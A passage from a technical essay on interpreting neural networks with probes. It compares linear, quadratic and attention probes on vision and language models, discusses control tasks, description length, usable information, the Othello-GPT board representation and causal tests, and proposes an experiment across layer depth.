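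The figure of 0.8% also depends on which probe is used to measure the information about colours and shapes. Huang and colleagues took the 5.7 bits that the linear probe extracted about objects and subtracted the 5.4 bits that a quadratic probe had found about colours and shapes. A linear probe found only 2.6 bits about colours and shapes. Subtracting those instead would leave 3.1 bits, or about 9% of the uncertainty. The quadratic probe would still have resolved about four times as much.

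This result is better evidence for conclusion 4 than the same-object result. Here the input is one vector, and a linear probe could succeed if the class token had a separate direction for each of the 64 objects, so the probe fails because of how DINOv2 encodes the scene. But Huang and colleagues compared these probes only on the final layer, so the result doesn't show that the problem grows with depth.

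The successful quadratic probe has a simple structure. Huang and colleagues built a version that scores a red square as

(*U*_red *z*) · (*V*_square *z*) + *b*

where *z* is the probe's input. Every red object shares the matrix *U*_red, and every square shares *V*_square. This version needed a sixth as many parameters and lost only 2.4 bits. As in the same-object probe, much of the information becomes available by comparing two linear projections.

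The patch embeddings contain most of the information missing from the class token. The attention probe nearly always gave the most weight to a patch on the object in question. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, by Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, similarly argues that the class token dilutes information about objects found in the interactions between patches.

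Once attention has selected the right patch, a linear readout might be enough. For example, if a patch embedding has one direction for red and another for square, each with a value of 0 or 1, the two values add up to more than 1.5 only for a red square. But Huang and colleagues used a quadratic readout after the attention step, so they didn't test whether a linear one would be enough.

Other models may encode combinations differently. According to *How can embedding models binding concepts* (2026), CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one component per object, such as "yellow square". A linear probe could detect that object if its component had a direction of its own. The paper also reports that CLIP's rule for combining attributes doesn't extend to new objects, so a probe might work only for combinations it was trained on. Similar models trained from scratch on synthetic scenes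 learned to recognise new combinations when their training data covered enough combinations.

### Angles and curved surfaces

Some apparent failures come from the choice of target. Suppose a layer encodes the direction θ in which an object faces as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). The two activations determine the direction completely, but a linear probe that predicts the angle in degrees does badly:

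| True angle | Activations | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0 | 180° |
| 90° | 0, 1 | 65° |
| 180° | −1, 0 | 180° |
| 270° | 0, −1 | 295° |

If all directions are equally common, the best linear probe for the angle θ has an R² of 6/π², or 0.61. The angle jumps from 360° back to 0° at a point where the activations change smoothly, and no weighted sum of the activations can reproduce that jump. A linear probe can predict cos θ and sin θ perfectly, however, and a standard formula converts them back to an angle. For stripes, which look the same after half a turn, the right targets are cos 2θ and sin 2θ.

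A curved code that doesn't close into a loop lowers a linear probe's score much less than one that does. If the object only faces directions between 0° and 180°, the best linear prediction of the angle itself has an R² of 0.99. A linear probe can therefore score highly even when the code is curved.

With class labels, a linear probe's success depends on which directions each class groups together. A linear probe on the circle can detect all directions within 45° of "up", because one straight cut separates that arc from the rest. The classes "up or down" and "left or right" each consist of two opposite arcs and have the same average, so a linear probe can't separate them unless the layer also encodes cos 2θ and sin 2θ.

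The curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues studied in InceptionV1 are a real example of an orientation code. If the detectors have evenly spaced preferred orientations θᵢ and similar response curves, the sum of their responses weighted by cos θᵢ is approximately a multiple of cos θ, where θ is the curve's orientation. Weighting by sin θᵢ gives sin θ in the same way, so a linear probe should find both. Gaps in the range of preferred orientations distort these sums, so the additional detectors that Gorton found would help. However, these detectors are in InceptionV1's early layers, and late layers may encode an object's pose differently.

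Linear probes may also miss information about position in the image in late layers. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates in DINOv2-Large, and the error rose markedly at layer 21. They conclude that the model gradually discards exact positions. However, the error would also rise if the model still encoded the positions but on a more strongly curved surface.

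### Regions instead of directions

A linear probe represents a property as a direction and gives an embedding a higher score the further it lies along that direction. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this description fits DINOv2-Base. Its sparse autoencoder used about eight of 32,000 learned directions for each embedding and reproduced more than 88% of the variance.

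Much of the model's content therefore fits a linear description. Linear probes for object categories used a wide range of directions, while those for distance used a smaller group related to familiar depth cues, such as perspective.

Other findings fit less well. The directions were more similar to one another than they would be if the model spread them as far apart as possible. The patch embeddings of a single image formed a smooth, connected set with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed positional information.

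Fel and colleagues propose that each embedding is a sum of several mixtures of typical examples, which they call archetypes. One mixture might place a patch among typical animals, another among colours and a third among textures. The idea follows from how attention works, since each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the model adds these outputs. A concept would then correspond to a bounded region near certain archetypes.

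The consequences for a linear probe depend on where the region lies. Suppose a mixture runs from a typical cat to a typical rabbit:

**h** = *t* · **rabbit** + (1 − *t*) · **cat**, with *t* between 0 and 1

A linear probe can recover the rabbit fraction *t* exactly, and a single threshold selects every image that is at least 80% rabbit. But a concept that covers only the middle, such as 40% to 60% rabbit, needs two thresholds. A linear probe would find the line on which this concept lies but couldn't separate the middle from both ends. A quadratic probe could, because (*t* − 0.5)² is small only in the middle.

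This account is still a hypothesis. We would also expect a smooth, low-dimensional set of embeddings if neighbouring patches simply had similar content, and concepts that tend to occur together can have similar directions. Fel and colleagues' evidence also comes from a single model, so it is unclear how often concepts in other vision models occupy a middle region that a linear probe would miss.

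## How can a test separate what a layer represents from what a probe can compute?

When a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, the layer may represent the property nonlinearly, or the probe may have computed the property itself. A probe as large as the whole network, for example, could match the network's accuracy from raw pixels. A higher score from a nonlinear probe at a late layer therefore doesn't establish conclusion 4 on its own.

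### Why information is the wrong measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved a general version of this point for language models. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which a representation *R* reduces our uncertainty about a label *T*:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T* before we see *R*, and H(*T* | *R*) is what remains after. A probe's expected log loss can't fall below H(*T* | *R*), so no probe overestimates the information *R* carries about *T*, and the probe with the lowest expected loss comes closest to the true value. On this view, researchers should always prefer the more powerful probe.

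Each layer of a vision model is a function of the image, so it can't contain more information about a label than the pixels do. If no two images produce exactly the same activations, the layer contains just as much, because one could in principle recover the image from it. Pimentel and colleagues make this argument about sentences and BERT, a language model. With a perfect probe, accuracy would therefore stay the same or fall with depth, and it would mostly reflect how much information the images contain about the label.

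Real probes learn from limited data, so they can underestimate how much information a representation contains. In six of the 11 languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested, BERT appeared to contain no more information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors did, and usually less. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less, but they appeared to because they were harder to learn from. The researchers conclude that future work should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but they leave open how to measure that.

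### Control tasks

One approach is to measure how well a probe can learn labels that the layer doesn't encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

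| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network's 0.1-point lead on the real task is poor evidence of a nonlinear code, since that network is also much better at memorising. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% with a linear probe, slightly below the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4, perhaps because a probe can identify individual words more easily in the first layer.

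Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe fit random labels. Both objections have some force, because a layer that identifies each word clearly makes the control task easier. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer, which makes it less useful for comparing depths.

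A random-label control is harder to design for images than for words, because photographs don't recur as words do. If every photograph had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new photographs, and selectivity would equal accuracy minus chance. The random labels must therefore belong to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves a similar problem for the reasoning steps of language models. One of its controls gives every state at the same position in a chain the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at that position. For images, a researcher could randomly divide object categories into two groups and test the probe on new photographs from the same categories. Hung and colleagues did much the same in IT when they replaced meaningful groups of objects with random ones.

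### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much data a probe needed. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this by imagining a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the first few labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to compress the next batch, and retrain on everything sent so far, repeating until all the labels are sent. Each compressed label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer, and the description length is the total number of bits sent.

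Here is an invented example with 1,600 photographs and two equally common labels:

| Photographs | Linear, bits per label | Network, bits per label | Linear, total | Network, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 80 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 140 | 160 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 240 | 160 |
| All | | | 610 | 650 |

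The network ends up more accurate, but the linear probe has the shorter code because it learned faster. This ranking depends on the size of the dataset, so a description length is meaningful only alongside the number of examples. If another 1,600 photographs took as many bits per label as the last batch, the totals would be 1,090 bits for the linear probe and 970 for the network.

In ELMo's word-embedding layer, a probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the control labels and only 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of ten probe settings, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

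### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead change the definition of information. They first fix a family *V* of allowed predictors, then define

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

H_V(*Y*) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in *V* can achieve without *X*, and H_V(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest with *X*. The difference, H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*), is ordinary mutual information if *V* contains every possible predictor. For linear regression with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, the difference is R² multiplied by the variance of the target.

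Computation can create usable information. An encrypted message has as much ordinary information as the plain text, but someone who can't decrypt it can use only the plain text. Similarly, in the "exactly one" example, if the four combinations of face and dog are equally common, the two units together carry one bit about the answer. A linear probe can use none of it, because the lowest loss comes from predicting 50% every time. A linear threshold can still classify three of the four cases correctly, so accuracy can be above chance even when the usable information is zero. Once a later layer adds a unit for the product *xy*, a linear probe can use the whole bit.

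Conclusion 4, stated precisely, is that nonlinear probes can use more information than linear probes, by a margin that grows with depth. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses a conditional version of usable information that suits the problem of powerful probes, because it measures how much a representation helps a predictor that already has some other input. If the other input is the image itself and a late layer adds nothing, the probe could have computed the property from the pixels, so its success is weak evidence about the layer.

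### Which nonlinear probes are principled?

None of these measures determines which probe family to use. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proposes a criterion with two requirements. The first concerns networks that produce identical outputs but use different coordinates internally. Under mild conditions, their last-layer activations differ only by an affine map, **h**′ = *A***h** + **b**, where *A* is invertible. A property shouldn't count as accessible in one network and inaccessible in the other, so rewriting any probe in the family for the new coordinates should give another probe in the family.

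The second requirement keeps the probe shallow by requiring every probe in the family to be a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. Lee and Kondor prove that the only continuous families meeting both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds all squares and products.

The diagonal quadratic probe from the same-object studies fails this test. Suppose the score for two patches with embeddings *x* and *y* is *x*₁*y*₁ − *x*₂*y*₂. If we rotate both embeddings by 45 degrees, the same score becomes *x*₁′*y*₂′ + *x*₂′*y*₁′, which the full quadratic probe can express but the diagonal one can't.

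Since a full quadratic probe has many weights, Lee and Kondor also used low-rank versions, which add up a few products of linear scores. They used the probes to predict whether a subject and a verb agree in number from language models' activations for the two words. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In the largest model, the AUROC was 0.755 for the linear probe, 0.872 for the full quadratic probe, which overfitted, and 0.955 for the rank-one version.

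The criterion is a good reason to avoid diagonal probes but a weaker reason to prefer quadratic probes over small neural networks. A ReLU network with ten hidden units also keeps its form when the coordinates change and fails only the second requirement. Low-rank quadratic probes, taken as their own family, fail that requirement too, since two rank-one probes can add up to a rank-two probe. They do at least lie inside a finite-dimensional family. Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry only for the final readout layer and acknowledge that middle layers may have different symmetries, which matters for any comparison across depth.

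### Othello-GPT

Another safeguard is to repeat the probing on a copy of the network with random weights, since nothing a probe finds there can come from training. The best-known use of this baseline concerns Othello-GPT, a small language-style model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it that a board existed. They then probed its eight layers for whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the error rates at layer 7:

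| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% | 2.5 points |
| Trained on random legal games | 22.2% | 1.7% | 20.5 points |

The nonlinear probe gained almost nothing on the untrained network, so its success on the trained one can't come from the probe's power alone. The researchers also edited the activations until the probe decoded a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

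In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The best linear accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, above the 98.7% that a nonlinear probe reached with the black and white labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) separately found the same linear code.

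A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. Colour therefore depends on ownership and turn together, in the same pattern as "exactly one", and a linear probe can't compute it from them. The untrained baseline had correctly shown that training created the board representation, but it couldn't reveal that the network linearly encoded ownership, a closely related property.

A low-rank quadratic probe for colour might have given a clue. If we write ownership and turn each as +1 or −1, their product gives the colour. If the layer also encodes the turn linearly, the probe would need only one product of two linear scores, and a researcher could inspect each factor. For the same reason, when a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one on a vision model, researchers should look for better labels before calling the code nonlinear.

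### Decodable but unused

A successful linear probe can also mislead, because the network may never use the property that the probe reads. Huang and Chang (2025) tested this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, with a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count black shapes. They used activation patching, copying activations from an image with two shapes into the model's processing of an image with one. If the model's answer changes from one to two, the copied activations influence the count.

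In the final layers, linear probes could read the count from a shape's patch embedding with over 90% accuracy, but patching that embedding left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate, yet patching the embedding could change the answer. Probes could read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. The images were simple and patching was tested on only 20 pairs. Still, the results suggest that the layers where probes are most accurate may not be the layers where a model uses the information.

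The way researchers fit a linear probe can also steer it towards unused directions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that ridge regression gives to each principal direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with a target whose variance is 1. Another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the first gets a weight of 0.05 and explains 25% of the target's variance, while the second gets a weight of 10 and explains only 1%. With λ/*n* = 1, the weights become about 0.05 and 0.001.

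Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B, a language model, for people's birth years. They replaced the part of one person's activations that lay along the probe's direction with another person's value, then measured the squared error between the model's predicted decade and the second person's decade of birth. With an unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. It fell to 7.1 with a ridge probe and 6.4 with a direction trained directly on the results of such edits. Yet the unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, partly because the probes were scored on their training data.

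Ablation tests whether a model uses a feature by removing it, and it needs a control because any damage can hurt a model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the effect of removing features that matter to both the probe and the model with the effect of removing equally large sets of random features or features that matter only to the probe. Removing the shared features changed the model's output substantially more often. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses a similar control in a vision encoder, comparing corruption at positions where probes are accurate with corruption at random positions. The shuffling experiment on DINOv2's embeddings would be easier to interpret with such a comparison.

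Causal tests don't remove the problem of probe capacity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm. In one language task, such maps passed the causal test perfectly even on networks with random weights. Editing experiments that use a nonlinear probe therefore also need to limit its capacity.

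### An experiment across depth

A direct test of conclusion 4 would compare several properties at every layer, starting with the pixels. Generated scenes would make the labels exact and allow the same objects to appear on many backgrounds.

| Kind of property | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Is the edge at a fixed place nearer vertical or horizontal? | The same orientations in two random groups |
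| Categorical | Does the scene show an animal or a vehicle? | The same categories in two random groups |
| Relational | In a scene with two shapes and two colours, which shape is red? | A random yes or no for each possible pair of objects |

No linear probe can compute whether two patches belong to the same object, however the layer is organised, so the relational task should have a single answer per scene.

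The models should include vision transformers trained in three ways, with labels, with DINOv3's method and as masked autoencoders, plus an untrained copy of each. Every layer in such a transformer has the same width, so the probe's input size doesn't change with depth as it does in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 results. Researchers would then fit linear, low-rank quadratic, attention and small-network probes to the same photographs, tuning each with equal effort.

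All four probes also need the same input. If the linear probe receives an average over patches and the attention probe receives every patch, the comparison repeats the pooling confound in the brain readouts. One solution is to give all four the full grid of patches, then rerun the linear, quadratic and small-network probes on the average. The attention probe should also be compared with a version that uses the same attention map for every image, which isolates the gain from choosing locations separately for each image.

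Let *L*ₖ and *N*ₖ be the usable information that the linear and nonlinear probes extract at layer *k*, and let a superscript 0 mark the untrained copy. The main score would be

*D*ₖ = (*N*ₖ − *L*ₖ) − (*N*ₖ⁰ − *L*ₖ⁰)

Measured in accuracy instead of bits, this is 20.5 − 2.5 = 18 percentage points at layer 7 of Othello-GPT. The researchers should report both differences as well as *D*ₖ, because an untrained layer can preserve much of the image, which a powerful probe can then use. Repeating the fits with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images would show whether the nonlinear probe's advantage is still growing and provide the description lengths.

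When a probe succeeds on the real task and does clearly worse on the control task, the last step is to edit the activations until the probe's answer changes. The model's output should change in the same direction, and by more than it does after random edits of equal size. Models without a suitable output would need a classifier trained on their last layer before the edits and then kept fixed. For linear probes, the ridge penalty should be chosen using a separate set of edited images.

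### Predicting the units from the image

Probing alone can't test the analogy with fMRI. The counterpart of an fMRI encoding study is to predict each unit's activation from features of the image. As Ivanova and colleagues point out, this shows how much of the unit's variation the features explain, whereas a probe can decode one property without accounting for anything else in the layer.

This part of the test must use the same features at every depth, such as pixels in one analysis and Gabor energies in another. A unit's activation has no measurement noise, and the network's layers up to that unit predict it from pixels with an R² of exactly 1. With enough data, 1 − R² for a linear map from pixels therefore measures how nonlinear the unit is in the pixels. Fitting quadratic maps and small networks would then show how simple that nonlinearity is. Researchers could also average groups of units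 and add noise until the noise ceiling matches the 36% in Allen and colleagues' data, to see how much of the nonlinearity an fMRI study would detect.

The simulation by Kay and colleagues suggests that the linear shortfall should grow with depth even if every layer performs the same operation. The important question is whether the advantage of nonlinear probes grows with the shortfall.

| Linear shortfall in predicting units | Advantage of nonlinear probes | Interpretation |
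|---|---|---|
| Grows with depth | Grows in trained networks but not in untrained ones, for all three properties | Supports conclusion 4 |
| Grows with depth | Stays level or shrinks | Counts against conclusion 4 |
| Grows with depth | Grows only for the relational property | Conclusion 4 holds for some properties |
| Grows with depth | Grows equally in untrained networks | The probes' own computation is a sufficient explanation |
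| Grows with depth | Grows only in masked autoencoders | The training task matters more than depth |
| Doesn't grow | Any pattern | The model lacks the gradient that fMRI studies report |

The pattern in the first row would be strong support only if it also survived the control tasks, the edits and a search for better labels. The black-and-white result in Othello-GPT did not survive all three. A flat curve would be convincing only if the nonlinear probes had enough data to find a known nonlinear code. The researchers could check this by adding an "exactly one" signal to the activations at each layer and confirming that the quadratic and small-network probes detect it while the linear probe doesn't.
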